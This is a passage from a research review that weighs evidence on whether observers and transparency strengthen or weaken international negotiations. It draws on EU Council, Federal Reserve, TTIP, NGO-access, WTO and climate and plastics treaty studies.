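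The data have two other weaknesses. First, they count only lunches recorded in official documents. A news agency reported more lunches in the 1990s than Kleine found in those documents, so some of the increase could reflect better reporting, although officials told Kleine that reporting practice had not changed. Second, foreign ministers accounted for the largest share of recorded meals and often discussed subjects such as the Middle East. The duty to meet in public covers draft laws but not diplomacy of that kind, so probably only a minority of the lunches moved lawmaking out of public view.

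Displacement is not always harmful. In *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (2024), Kleine and Huntington argued that private discussions over lunch made it easier for leaders to agree. The Council may therefore avoid gridlock partly because of the lunches. If so, Hagemann and Franchino's findings do not show what would happen with observers at the ministers' lunches.

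A newer dataset may help measure how much ministers decide in public. Cross, Hoerner and colleagues, in *Glimpsing Behind Closed Doors*, transcribed the videos of all public Council debates from 2011 to 2024. Their dataset, DICEU+, records who spoke, on which draft law and at what stage, and they are using it to estimate the share of decision-making that citizens can see. The videos don't cover private conversations, such as those over lunch. But if ministers say little on camera about a contested law and then announce a compromise, researchers can check that law for displacement of the negotiations into private settings.

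### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Transcripts from the US Federal Reserve show more closely what people say in private. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, had taped its meetings for years to help staff write the minutes. Members generally believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan acknowledged that typed transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish transcripts about five years after each meeting.

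This created an unusual natural experiment, because researchers could compare what members of the same committee said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it. The change came from outside and applied to every meeting, so members had not chosen which discussions to expose.

Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), studied whether members voiced disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposal. They distinguished this from formal votes against him, which were already public and always rare. Members became less likely to voice dissent after 1993. The finding fits a model in which experts worry about their reputations and a member who disagrees with the chairman risks looking wrong.

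The laboratory negotiators became more contentious in front of an audience, while the committee members became more agreeable. An audience seems to push people towards whatever makes them look good to it, which probably explains the difference. A negotiator's constituents want to see someone fight for their side. A central banker has no side to fight for in the same sense and wants to look competent, which may mean agreeing with colleagues.

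Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), analyzed the transcripts by computer to look for benefits of publicity as well as costs. They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity. This is close to the test that Fingleton and Raith's model suggests. The comparison also accounts for events that affected all members, such as the committee's decision in 1994 to start announcing rate changes right after its meetings.

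After the change, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee reviewed the state of the economy. But in the later discussion of what to do about interest rates, they asked fewer questions, interrupted less and talked more like Greenspan. Publicity therefore made them better prepared but less willing to challenge others.

To weigh the two effects, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others later talked about. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure of good decisions and does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

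The comparison with a treaty conference is also limited because the committee's members share a legal mandate, decide by majority and meet regularly under a powerful chairman. Delegates to a conference represent governments with conflicting interests, and many already read from instructions. A delegate with a strong brief from a ministry may have less room to prepare more or to conform. The results may apply better to scientific advisory groups and technical committees, where members are supposed to give their own judgement.

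### The transatlantic trade talks

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, soon faced protests about secrecy. In November 2014 it announced it would publish more of its proposals. It released its positions on regulation but withheld those on market access, such as tariffs, where it expected to trade concessions. The United States did not publish its positions.

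*Contested EU trade governance* (Heldt, 2019) draws on documents from the talks and interviews with EU officials in Brussels in January 2016. The new policy changed how officials communicated. Because the public could request emails about TTIP, officials became careful about what they put in writing and shifted discussions to phone calls and private meetings, which left no document to release. In the Council, negotiators moved from a public room to a private one. The shift from writing to speech in this case also makes later scrutiny harder, because even an investigator with full access would find no record.

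Some officials thought that publication had strengthened the EU's bargaining position. American groups that liked an EU proposal, such as one on sustainable development, could press their government to accept it. Publishing a position also made it look less like a bluff, much as official records do in Hagemann and Franchino's model. But Heldt found that the strategy did not win greater concessions from the Americans. Publication also left the Commission less freedom to bargain, because national politicians could object in public to its offers.

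Heldt concluded that partial transparency increased the protests and contributed to the failure of the talks, which stalled in September 2016. Heldt argued that releasing some texts drew attention to the ones still secret. In March 2015, after the Commission had begun publishing texts, 375 civil society organisations called for the rest to be released. About 200,000 people demonstrated in Berlin that autumn.

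The sequence of events does not show that publication caused the protests to grow. In July 2014, four months before the new policy, 48 groups submitted a petition to stop the talks, and opponents objected to the agreement's content as well as the secrecy. Protests might have grown as much, or more, if the Commission had published nothing. Heldt suggests that full disclosure by both sides could have calmed the opposition, but this is untested because the United States never agreed to it. The evidence for displacement is stronger because officials said they had changed their own behaviour and explained why.

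### Live observation, published records and delayed records

These cases involve different kinds of openness, and what an outsider can do depends on when they learn of an offer. An observer in the room learns of it while delegates can still change it. Only this arrangement lets a scientist correct a mistaken estimate before it enters the text, but it also gives a campaigner the best chance to mobilise opposition to a concession. The laboratory experiments come closest to this arrangement, and they suggest that negotiators bargain harder when watched, at least when the audience is their own side.

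Publishing governments' positions after a decision is too late for outsiders to offer advice, but it can still discourage bluffing and lets voters see where their government ended up. The Council's records mostly show these final positions without revealing each step towards a compromise, which may be why ministers accepted them. TTIP was an intermediate case, because the Commission published proposals while the talks were still going on. Opponents could use them to fight the agreement, and American groups could use them to lobby for parts of it.

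A transcript published after five years cannot help anyone mobilise during the talks, but the Federal Reserve's experience shows that people change their behaviour anyway. The effect may be weaker for delegates who expect to have changed posts by then, or whose governments will have left office, and stronger for scientists, whose professional reputations last longer.

Delegates can also get around each rule in a different way. They can avoid a live observer by moving to a smaller meeting, or a written record by talking on the phone. Members of a rate-setting committee have less scope for this because they have to meet and vote together. Delegates at a treaty conference can meet in many places, so opening contact groups to observers may achieve little if five delegates settle the last disputed paragraph in a corridor.

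Admitting a few scientists under a promise of confidentiality and publishing a transcript years later would give delegates scientific advice while reducing the immediate pressure on them. Delegates could still move their talks elsewhere, but the transcript would eventually give researchers a record of the failed offers made in the room.

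## Statistical comparisons across treaties, organisations and trade disputes

Experiments and rule changes provide little evidence of how strict a treaty would be if observers watched the negotiations. Political scientists have studied large collections of real agreements and decisions, comparing cases where NGOs played a large part in the talks with cases where they played a small one. NGO involvement was not randomly assigned, so every comparison has to deal with the selection problem.

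### NGO access and the depth of environmental regimes

The most direct test of strictness is Böhmelt and Betzold's *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, which covers environmental regimes from 1946 to 1998. A regime is the set of rules that states use to manage a shared problem, usually built on one or more treaties. The paper's data come from the International Regimes Database, which records experts' answers to a standard list of questions about each regime. The database splits some regimes into periods, so whaling, for example, appears once for 1946 to 1982 and again for 1982 to 1998.

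The experts rated a regime's depth from 1 to 5 by comparing its rules with those they thought the problem required. A regime with a few weak rules scored 1, and one with comprehensive and strong rules scored 5. The coding instructions' example of a deep regime was the ozone regime after governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

Depth in this sense differs slightly from stringency because it takes no account of what states would have done anyway. Suppose ten states ban a chemical that their factories have already stopped using. If the treaty is detailed and covers every use, an expert might give it a 5, even though it changes nobody's behaviour. The rating is still a much closer measure of stringency than a count of treaties or signatures.

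For each NGO, the experts recorded whether it had been an observer, a member of a national delegation or a member of the negotiating body, and whether it had put pressure on delegates from inside or outside the talks. Böhmelt and Betzold removed business associations and any other groups without environmental aims. They then turned the roles into a scale of access and gave each regime the highest level any group had reached. A single group could therefore determine a regime's score, even if the rest had far less access.

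They also measured how many groups took part, using a formula that political scientists developed to count the parties in a parliament:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here each *s* is one group's share of the groups' total access. In Böhmelt and Betzold's example, three groups have access scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, or shares of 43%, 43% and 14%. The formula gives 2.58 groups instead of three because the third has so little access. But three groups with equal scores count as three whether their access is good or poor, so the result does not measure the level of access.

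Regimes tended to be deeper, with more and stronger rules, where an environmental group had a higher level of access and where more groups took part. Both associations held with and without controls for how well the parties understood the problem, how unevenly power was spread among them, and how many states were causing the damage.

Böhmelt and Betzold's third prediction was that the effect of access would depend on how many groups were participating, because they reasoned that more groups bring more information and more varied ideas. The effect did depend on the number of groups, but not in the way they had predicted. The predicted pattern also did not appear when they used the groups' average access instead of the highest. Governments therefore should not assume that giving NGOs more access and admitting more of them will each add a separate benefit.

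The ratings are rough. Böhmelt and Betzold measured agreement between experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Most variables scored at least 0.2, which by convention counts as only "fair" agreement. If two experts would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.2 means they agreed on 60%.

Random mistakes of this kind would usually hide an association rather than create one, so they do not undermine the positive result. A shared bias would be more serious, because an expert who admired a regime might have rated its rules generously and also given NGOs more credit for their part in it. Böhmelt and Betzold also conceded that their data measure the amount of NGO participation better than its quality.

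NGOs might also have chosen to attend the talks that already looked likely to produce a strong agreement. Böhmelt and Betzold tested for this by estimating two equations together, one for the effect of NGOs on depth and one for the effect of depth on NGOs. NGO involvement predicted depth, but depth did not significantly predict NGO involvement. They took this as evidence that NGOs influence depth, and not the reverse.

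Such a test requires a variable that affects NGO involvement but has no direct effect on depth. The equations use duration, which is a questionable choice. A longer process gives NGOs more time to get involved, but governments may also use the extra time to write detailed rules, in which case the test attributes some of the effect of time to NGOs.

The test also does not rule out a common cause. A surge of public concern about the ozone layer, for instance, could bring campaigners to the talks and also push governments towards tougher limits that they might have accepted without the campaigners. Following the same regime over time reduces this problem, because the regime's permanent features cannot explain a change in depth. Böhmelt and Betzold tried this and found only minor differences from their main results, but the method excludes every regime whose depth never changed.

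Böhmelt and Betzold reasonably did not claim that NGOs caused the greater depth. Their study still makes it harder to argue that environmental groups generally weaken agreements. If they did, NGOs would be associated with shallower agreements, unless some other factor hid the effect. But the data exclude talks that collapsed.

### Participation and the number of decisions

Other researchers have counted decisions instead of rating them. Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* covers the years 1975 to 2017 and 15 policy-making bodies in eight organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization and the International Whaling Commission. It compares the number of non-state organisations, including businesses and trade unions, that attended each body as observers with the number of policies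 the body adopted at its next yearly round of meetings. It is a conference paper and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

Where possible, Vikberg compared two main bodies within each organisation in the same year, because simply comparing busy and quiet years would mislead. An epidemic, for example, might bring more health charities to the WHO and also lead its members to pass more resolutions, without the charities having any effect. But an epidemic should add to the work of both the WHO's assembly of all members and its smaller executive board. If attendance and output rise in the assembly while neither changes on the board, the epidemic is a less likely explanation.

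This design controls for anything that affects the whole organisation equally in a given year, but not for causes that affect only one body, such as a dispute that the assembly must settle alone.

Vikberg found no overall relationship between the number of participants and the number of policies adopted, and little evidence that civil society groups increase output more than business groups do. A relationship appeared only when Vikberg separated bodies with active access, where observers could make statements, from those with passive access, where they could only watch. Ten more participants were associated with about 4% more policies under active access and about 2% fewer under passive access.

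The whaling organisation illustrates the pattern. Its main commission let NGOs speak for most of the period, and output rose along with attendance in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its scientific committee mostly limited NGOs to observing, and attendance there fell over the period while output rose. But a political commission and a committee of scientists differ in many ways other than their speaking rules, so the contrast is weak evidence for the value of active access.

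Vikberg also found diminishing returns. An increase from 10 participants to 20 was associated with 5% more policies, and an increase from 90 to 100 with 4% more. Beyond about 365 participants, further increases were associated with fewer policies. Most bodies had 20 to 40 participants, and only the Ministerial Conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ever exceeded 365, in four years. One of them was 2003, when the conference in Cancún failed. Vikberg quotes an account in which activists contributed to the failure by strengthening the position of developing countries, although those countries were already in conflict with richer ones over trade.

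The Ministerial Conference also strongly affects the findings about access. It is an unusually crowded body with passive access, so Vikberg ran the analysis again without it. Active access kept its advantage in the less strict model, which does not require two bodies from the same organisation, but passive access looked better in the stricter model.

Without the Ministerial Conference, the estimate for active access stayed close to 4% more policies for every ten participants in both models. The estimate for passive access in the stricter model jumped from 2% fewer policies to about 34% more, which is too large to believe. Removing the Conference leaves the WTO's other body, the General Council, with nothing to be compared with, so the whole WTO drops out and few bodies with passive access remain. Vikberg considered the less strict model more reliable in this case. The positive figure for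 active access therefore deserves more confidence than the negative one for passive access. The estimated peak also fell, from 365 participants to well under 200.

The margins of error are also hard to trust, because the standard method for calculating them works well only with many more than the eight organisations studied. A body's rules on access rarely change, so the data mostly show differences between bodies rather than what happens when one body lets its observers speak.

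Even a secure result would not show that observers make decisions stricter, because Vikberg's measure counts a resolution on office procedures the same as a ban on commercial whaling. Delegates could double their measured output by splitting each resolution in two. If NGOs persuaded them to spend a whole meeting on one demanding rule instead of passing five weak ones, measured output would fall by 80%. For two bodies without lists of decisions, Vikberg instead counted the agenda items on which members decided something. Vikberg accepted that more policies do not solve more problems if members have watered them down or do not comply with them.

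Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren (2022), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, studied a larger sample, 30 organisations from 1980 to 2015. They examined the opportunities organisations' rules gave outsiders rather than how many outsiders came. Vikberg, who built on their counts of decisions, lists their study among those that found a negative relationship or none. The same list includes research that found consulting outside groups slowed EU lawmaking, particularly when many groups took part.

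These findings are compatible with Böhmelt and Betzold's, because observers could slow a body down and still leave it with stronger rules. None of the studies measured both speed and strength for the same negotiations.

### Do governments ratify treaties that admit observers?

A strict treaty can achieve less than a weak one if few states ratify it. In *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer examined whether governments are more willing to ratify treaties that give NGOs and other non-state groups access to later meetings of the parties. They followed 154 countries and 178 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2011.

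The Montreal Protocol, for example, allows qualified organisations to attend as observers unless at least a third of the parties present object, the same threshold as in the climate talks' rule on contact groups. A convention against driftnet fishing in the South Pacific has no such clause. Two people coded each treaty separately and agreed in 94% of cases, and a third helped settle the rest.

Koubi and colleagues adapted their coding from Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*. They scored the range of groups that a treaty admits, the depth of their rights, and how permanent those rights are. They combined the three scores into an index:

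intensity = (range + depth) × permanence

Suppose a treaty admits any group that meets certain criteria (2 for range), lets it observe but not speak (1 for depth), and allows the parties to exclude it on request (0.75 for permanence). The treaty's intensity score is (2 + 1) × 0.75, or 2.25. The maximum score is 6, for a treaty that permanently gives every interested group full rights, such as a vote.

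Koubi and colleagues found that granting any access raised the chance that an average country would ratify in a given year by about three percentage points. Going from low-intensity to high-intensity access raised it by about two points. Promising assistance to developing countries had a larger effect, of about seven points.

Koubi and colleagues calculated that high-intensity access raised the chance of ratification within five years by about 0.3. This figure comes from a simulation of the years 1950 to 1954 and cannot be typical, because a yearly difference of 0.02 can add at most 0.10 over five years.

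In an analysis of all three parts of the index together, the range of groups and the permanence of access seemed to matter, but the depth of groups' rights did not. This fits poorly with Vikberg's finding that the right to speak is what matters. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and treaties that score high on one part of the index tend to score high on the others, which makes their effects hard to separate.

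The clauses that Koubi and colleagues coded apply to meetings held after governments have written the treaty. Governments could draft a text entirely in closed sessions and still promise to admit observers later, so the study does not test whether observers in the drafting room help or hinder ratification. It is evidence against the fear that governments will stay away from a treaty if it opens their later meetings to outsiders. But governments that want a treaty to succeed may be both quicker to ratify it and more willing to open its meetings, in which case the clause itself has no effect on ratification.

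NGOs can also press for ratification at home. *Is There a Democracy–Civil Society Paradox in Global Environmental Governance?* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi, 2013) measured how long 153 countries took to ratify 268 global environmental treaties between 1973 and 2006. It counted the environmental NGOs in each country that had registered with the International Union for Conservation of Nature. In about three quarters of the country–treaty pairs, the country had not ratified the treaty by the end of the data.

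Each additional NGO raised the rate of ratification by 5.6% in the most autocratic countries and by 1.5% in the most democratic. One more NGO would therefore raise a 10% chance of ratifying in a given year to about 10.6% in a full autocracy and about 10.2% in a full democracy. When Bernauer and colleagues added controls such as income and trade, the effect in full democracies disappeared.

They gave three reasons why NGOs might matter less in democracies. Citizens there have other ways to learn and complain about environmental problems. Elected leaders need broad support, so they already have a reason to provide public goods such as clean air. Democracies also have more NGOs, which compete for politicians' attention and find it harder to agree on what to ask for.

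Bernauer and colleagues also suggested that democracies with many NGOs may accept more ambitious obligations, which then cost more to carry out and take longer to ratify. Their example was the United States, which helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but failed to ratify it. If they are right, slow ratification could result from stricter terms, and a researcher who looked only at ratification would mistake the NGOs' success in securing those terms for failure.

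The number of NGOs, rather than democracy itself, might explain part of the pattern. No autocracy in the data had 30 or more NGOs, while some democracies had more than 60. A country's third NGO probably adds more than its sixtieth under any form of government. The study also counts domestic organisations, many of which may never have sent anyone to a negotiation.

Koubi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker that found only limited evidence that demanding treaties attract fewer parties. This suggests that the bad outcome in the earlier example of ten states, where doubling the target drove away most of the parties, is less common than it might seem, although it could still happen with any particular treaty.

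### Private settlements of trade disputes

Negotiators in a closed room can also make a deal that harms governments outside it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (Kucik and Pelc, 2015) tested for this in WTO disputes from 1995 to 2011. When one member complains about another's trade barriers, the two must first try to settle in private. If they fail, a panel can hear the case and publish a ruling. About 63% of disputes never reach a ruling.

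Under WTO rules, a country that lowers a barrier for one member must lower it for all of them. But the other members often learn very little about a private settlement. In one case, they received a one-sentence notice that Hungary and Croatia had found a satisfactory solution. This lack of information makes it easier for the two sides to tailor a concession. In earlier trade talks, for example, Japan responded to American pressure by creating a special category of beef that only the United States exported. It opened its market to that category and kept its barriers against other beef.

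Kucik and Pelc compared the accused country's imports of the disputed goods from the complainant with its imports from other members over the five years after each dispute. They adjusted for the size of each economy and for trade before the dispute. After private settlements, their model predicted imports of $750,000 a year from a complainant and $484,000 from another member. The first figure is 55% higher, although Kucik and Pelc put the gap at 68%. After public rulings, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

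Disputes that settle early may differ from those that go to a ruling. If a barrier hurts only the complainant, for instance, the two sides may find it easier to settle, and only the complainant will gain when the barrier comes down. Kucik and Pelc reported that large differences remained after they accounted for whether a dispute mainly concerned two countries. They also found that the United States and the EU did little better from private settlements than other complainants, so the gap does not seem to come from strong members bullying weak ones.

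Other WTO members with an interest in a dispute can join the private consultations as third parties. Kucik and Pelc found that their presence significantly reduced the gap between complainants and the rest of the membership. Third parties could have this effect while defending only their own interests, because a deal that treated them fairly tended to help absent members too. A Japanese trade official told Kucik and Pelc that preventing discrimination was one of Japan's main reasons for joining disputes as a third party.

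But third parties also made settlement harder. Earlier research by Busch and Reinhardt found that the odds of settling fell by more than half when third parties were present, and Kucik and Pelc reached the same conclusion. If two disputes in three would otherwise have settled, halving the odds would reduce that to one in two. Bargaining theory predicts this trade-off. With more people in the room, the two sides agree less often, but their agreements are fairer to those outside.

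In some ways third parties resemble observers more closely than the NGOs in the other studies do, since they enter the room where bargaining happens. However, they are governments with their own trade to protect, and unlike NGOs, they can bring a complaint if they dislike the result. The study also measures who gains from an agreement rather than how strict it is. The nearest equivalent in a safety treaty might be a small drafting group that exempts its own members' industries and leaves other countries with the risk.

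### Formal access and informal sessions

All of these studies except Kucik and Pelc's work on third parties measure formal rights, attendance or the number of NGOs in a country. None records whether an NGO was in the informal session where delegates settled the text. In the International Regimes Database, "observer" can describe a scientist who followed the drafting for weeks or a campaigner who sat at the back of the plenary. A formal measure would count the Bonn climate talks of October 2015 as open, even though the "spin-off" groups were closed.

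Studies could underestimate or overestimate observers' influence. If observers influence a text mainly in informal sessions, studies that group those admitted to the sessions with those kept out will underestimate the effect. But if opening the formal meetings leads delegates to bargain in private, a researcher may credit openness with an agreement made in secret.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
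|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmelt and Betzold | Environmental regimes, 1946–1998 | Depth of rules, as rated by experts | Deeper rules with more NGO access and more NGOs | A common cause could explain the association |
| Vikberg | 15 bodies in eight organisations, 1975–2017 | Number of policies adopted | No overall effect; about 4% more policies per ten participants with active access, 2% fewer with passive | Counts decisions of any strength; the passive result depends on one WTO body |
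| Sommerer and colleagues | Access rules in 30 organisations, 1980–2015 | Number of policies adopted | Negative or no relationship, according to Vikberg | Measures rules, not who took part |
| Koubi and colleagues | 154 countries and 178 treaties, 1950–2011 | Ratification | Any access adds about 0.03 to the yearly chance | Covers access to later meetings, not to the drafting |
| Bernauer and colleagues | 153 countries and 268 treaties, 1973–2006 | Time until ratification | Each NGO raises the rate by 5.6% in full autocracies and 1.5% in full democracies | Counts NGOs at home, not observers |
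| Kucik and Pelc | WTO disputes, 1995–2011 | Imports after the dispute | Private settlements favour complainants; third parties reduce the gap | Third parties are governments, and the outcome is not strictness |

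## Case studies of climate and plastics negotiations

The statistical studies compare many agreements but cannot show what any one observer did. Researchers who study single negotiations try to trace a particular argument or phrase from an observer to a delegate and then into the agreement's text. They have studied the climate talks closely. The current talks on a plastics treaty are a second case, and they include a bitter dispute over observers' access.

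### How researchers trace influence

A common method for assessing observers' influence comes from the political scientists Betsill and Corell, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008. They define influence as deliberately communicating something to a negotiator who acts differently as a result. Attending the talks or getting the desired outcome does not by itself count as influence. *Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig, 2011) used this method to study environmental groups at the climate talks.

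The researcher collects evidence of what observers told delegates and what the delegates did next, using interviews, drafts and meeting notes. The researcher looks for effects on the process in how delegates understood the problem, what reached the agenda, and what positions the key states took, then checks the final text for effects on the outcome. Influence is low if observers tried to affect the negotiations and failed, moderate if they affected only the process, and high if they also affected the outcome.

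The hardest step in measuring an observer's influence is working out what would have happened without the observer. Suppose an NGO gives a delegate a sentence about methane leaks, the delegate proposes it, and it ends up in the agreed text. If the delegate's ministry had published the same sentence a month earlier, the NGO probably changed nothing. Rietig therefore used separate questions in a questionnaire to ask NGOs whether the 2009 Copenhagen Accord contained text their organisation had drafted and whether it contained text that reflected their aims.

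At the Copenhagen climate talks, environmental NGOs and most developing countries both wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C. Rietig did not count this agreement as NGO influence, because both had drawn on the same reports by the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

The method works least well for closed sessions, which matter most to this question. Closed sessions leave few records, so researchers depend on participants' memories. NGOs have a reason to exaggerate their influence to donors, and diplomats have a reason to play it down. The method also misses cases where delegates drop a weak proposal simply because campaigners are watching, since there is no message to trace.

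Observers can have high influence on a weak agreement. A trade association that persuades delegates to delete a binding target would score as high on influence as a campaign group that persuades them to add one.

### Copenhagen, 2009

More than 30,000 people attended the Copenhagen climate conference, about 20,000 of them from civil society. Between 2009 and 2011, Rietig interviewed 28 government delegates and 11 people from environmental groups, collected 51 detailed survey responses, and observed 85 meetings and other events. On Betsill and Corell's scale, the environmental groups' influence was low. They helped change how delegates talked about climate change, but did not change the agenda, the positions of the most powerful governments or the wording of the result.

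Lobbyists from Climate Action Network prepared detailed plans, met for hours each day to coordinate, and approached delegates in hotel bars at two in the morning. But the delegates already had their instructions by then, and every government delegate Rietig interviewed said that lobbying could not change a position once the national authorities had decided it. Delegates also saw environmental groups as advocates who wanted something from them, and valued academics more because of their expertise.

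At the end of the conference, the heads of state set aside the text that diplomats had spent months preparing, and a small group of them drafted the Copenhagen Accord. The organisers had restricted NGOs' entry to the crowded venue in the final days, but letting more of them in would have made little difference to the drafting, because even senior NGO advisers on developing countries' delegations had to wait in the plenary hall with those countries' heads of state.

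Copenhagen is a poor test of excluding observers because the negotiators excluded most governments too. The accord aimed to limit warming to 2°C. If the small island states had been in the room, they might have won a stricter target without help from NGOs. Defenders of closed negotiations can point out that a small private group produced a text where a large conference had failed. But the full conference only took note of the text, which fell short of what most developing countries had asked for.

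Campaigners had more effect from outside the room. Rietig rated the influence of demonstrations and media campaigns as moderate to high. Comparing the provisional and final lists of participants showed that many of the 110 heads of state who attended had decided to come at short notice. Rietig thought that public attention had made it politically more damaging to go home with nothing, and may have saved the talks from collapse.

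The posturing models predict the opposite, probably because the public in them distrusts a negotiator who compromises, whereas the crowds at Copenhagen would have blamed leaders for failing to agree. But pressure to reach an agreement does not ensure a strict one. The evidence that this pressure rescued the talks is also thin, since governments had themselves pushed for a high-level summit and nobody knows whether the leaders would have walked out without the pressure.

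If campaigners get much of their influence from publicity, limits on their contact with the press could matter as much as limits on seats. Climate Action Network gives a daily "Fossil of the Day" award to countries it accuses of blocking progress, and delegations report these awards to their ministries as bad publicity. The limit on the network's press conferences at Bonn in June 2026 made it harder to embarrass delegates, though campaigners could still advise them.

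### Earlier access, and seats on delegations

A companion study of the same talks, *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011), found that academics' influence depended heavily on timing. It was high while governments were defining the problem and consulting experts, fell as each government settled its position, fell again when blocs such as the EU agreed on a common line, and had almost disappeared by the final high-level meetings. An Irish delegate said the ministry needed advice just after the previous year's conference, because once the EU had a position there was "a very small margin" for moving away from it.

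Scientists on delegations were an exception. One of Japan's delegates worked for a research organisation and had persuaded the government to include them. When this delegate made a proposal in a contact group, the chair asked them how to phrase it. This gave the delegate direct influence over the wording, although they still had to agree it with other countries in Japan's bloc.

These findings are plausible, but they follow partly from how Rietig scores individual influence. The score combines four indicators: timing, personal ability, initiative, and how much of an insider the person is. A delegation member therefore scores higher than an observer even before the researcher looks at the text. The interviews are better evidence because diplomats described in their own words when and from whom they took advice.

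Rietig found that most environmental advisers on delegations had joined those of developing countries that already shared their aims. Such an adviser can help an ally argue its case but may have no contact with the governments blocking a deal.

Civil society representatives often serve on national delegations to the climate talks. *Civil society participation in global governance* (Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer, 2013) reports that more than 70% of the countries at the 2011 Durban conference had at least one such representative on their delegation, and that these representatives made up about 18% of all delegation members. The definition of civil society is broad and includes businesses and trade associations.

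Böhmelt and colleagues also surveyed 50 government delegates at Durban. Among those whose delegations included civil society, 88% thought it important that these members observe the talks and report back to the public at home, while only 42% thought it important that they be able to speak for the delegation in the negotiations. Seventy-nine percent agreed that including them made it easier to win citizens' support for the government's position. Many governments apparently value these members more for their ability to vouch for a deal than for their ability to improve it.

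That role is hard to combine with confidentiality. Several delegates worried that civil society members might reveal sensitive positions or depart from the agreed line. A government that wants an NGO to reassure the public has to let it say something about the talks, but probably not which last-minute concessions the government made.

In Böhmelt's earlier study of delegations from 1995 to 2004, rich countries were much more likely than poor ones to include civil society. The estimated probability was about 9% for small island states, compared with 27% for other countries. The study cast doubt on the idea that governments include outsiders for their expertise, and its results are hard to reconcile with Rietig's description of developing countries as relying heavily on outside experts. Böhmelt's broad definition of civil society does not explain the difference, because the pattern was similar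 for environmental groups alone. Practice may have changed between 2004 and 2009, or Rietig's interviews may have covered unusually well-connected experts.

Neither Böhmelt's study nor the later one with Koubi and Bernauer tested whether agreements became stricter when delegations included outsiders. Together with Rietig's work, they suggest that an NGO with limited money should spend it on lobbying its own government's ministries several months before a conference. Whether that makes the final text stricter depends on which government the NGO persuades.

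### The plastics talks, 2022 to 2025

In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly launched negotiations on a treaty covering the "full life cycle" of plastic, with a two-year deadline. The main dispute is over production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address its growth, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and prefer to focus on waste.

Negotiators have closed many of the important meetings.

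| Date | Meeting | Access for observers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Expert groups in Bangkok | Closed | Preparation for the next session |
| November–December 2024 | Fifth session, Busan | Key consultations for states only | No treaty |
| August 2025 | Resumed fifth session, Geneva | Some informal meetings closed | Deadlock over production and other issues |
| March 2026 | Talks among 20 countries in Tokyo | Closed, by invitation | No public record of countries' positions |
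| May 2026 | Talks in Dakar, led by the UK and Senegal | Closed, by invitation | No proposals, according to the UK |
| June–July 2026 | Heads of delegation in Nairobi | Closed | Material for the chair's paper |
| March 2027 | Next formal session, Nairobi | Chair has promised earlier arrangements | Due |

The Geneva session was meant to be the last, but the 183 countries taking part adjourned without agreement. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso, resigned soon afterwards. In *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*, McGlone and Ogembo quote Ana Rocha of the NGO network GAIA, who said a "succession of informal spaces" had gradually taken over the negotiations.

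### The closed meetings of 2026

The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, took over in February 2026. Informal meetings between formal sessions are normal, but this gap of about 18 months is much longer than usual. The countries invited to the Tokyo meeting produce 60% of the world's oil and 70% of its plastic. The chair and a member of the secretariat also attended. Cheikh Sylla, Senegal's delegate and a member of the group that assists the chair, told McGlone and Ogembo that the two officials' presence meant the discussions could influence the wider process.

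According to Sylla, some countries at the Dakar meeting tried to reopen the definition of "full life cycle". A narrower definition could exclude production from the treaty before formal talks resumed. The UK government replied that the meeting was not a substitute for formal negotiations.

According to the schedule in *Traité plastique* (Jennifer D., 2026), heads of delegation met in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July. Observers were not invited. Cordano instead offered them webinars and suggested that the more than 700 observer organisations choose a few contacts to represent them. Some feared that this would set a precedent for limiting access to formal sessions. Cordano said the aim was to strengthen observers' engagement.

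In *The Plastics Treaty Process Needs Greatly Improved Observer Participation*, Boljkovac (2026), who heads the environmental organisation Green Cross International, described asking Cordano at one of these webinars, on 14 July, whether observers could meet governments in person before March. Boljkovac understood the answer to be no, and objected that observers talking to the chair while governments talk to each other is not consultation.

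If Rietig's findings about timing apply to plastics, closing these months of talks could reduce observers' influence more than closing the last night of a conference, because governments are still working out what they could accept. But Rietig's findings also suggest that groups shut out of Nairobi can still affect the talks through their own environment ministries, where they probably have more influence anyway. This helps less when a group's government does not listen to it.

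### The chair's paper

The closed meetings have now produced Cordano's "aid to negotiations", an informal paper that offers possible wording for each article, based on what the heads of delegation told him. The first version was out by 12 August, and campaigners warned that it diluted key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). On 1 October, the headline of CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) was more hopeful.

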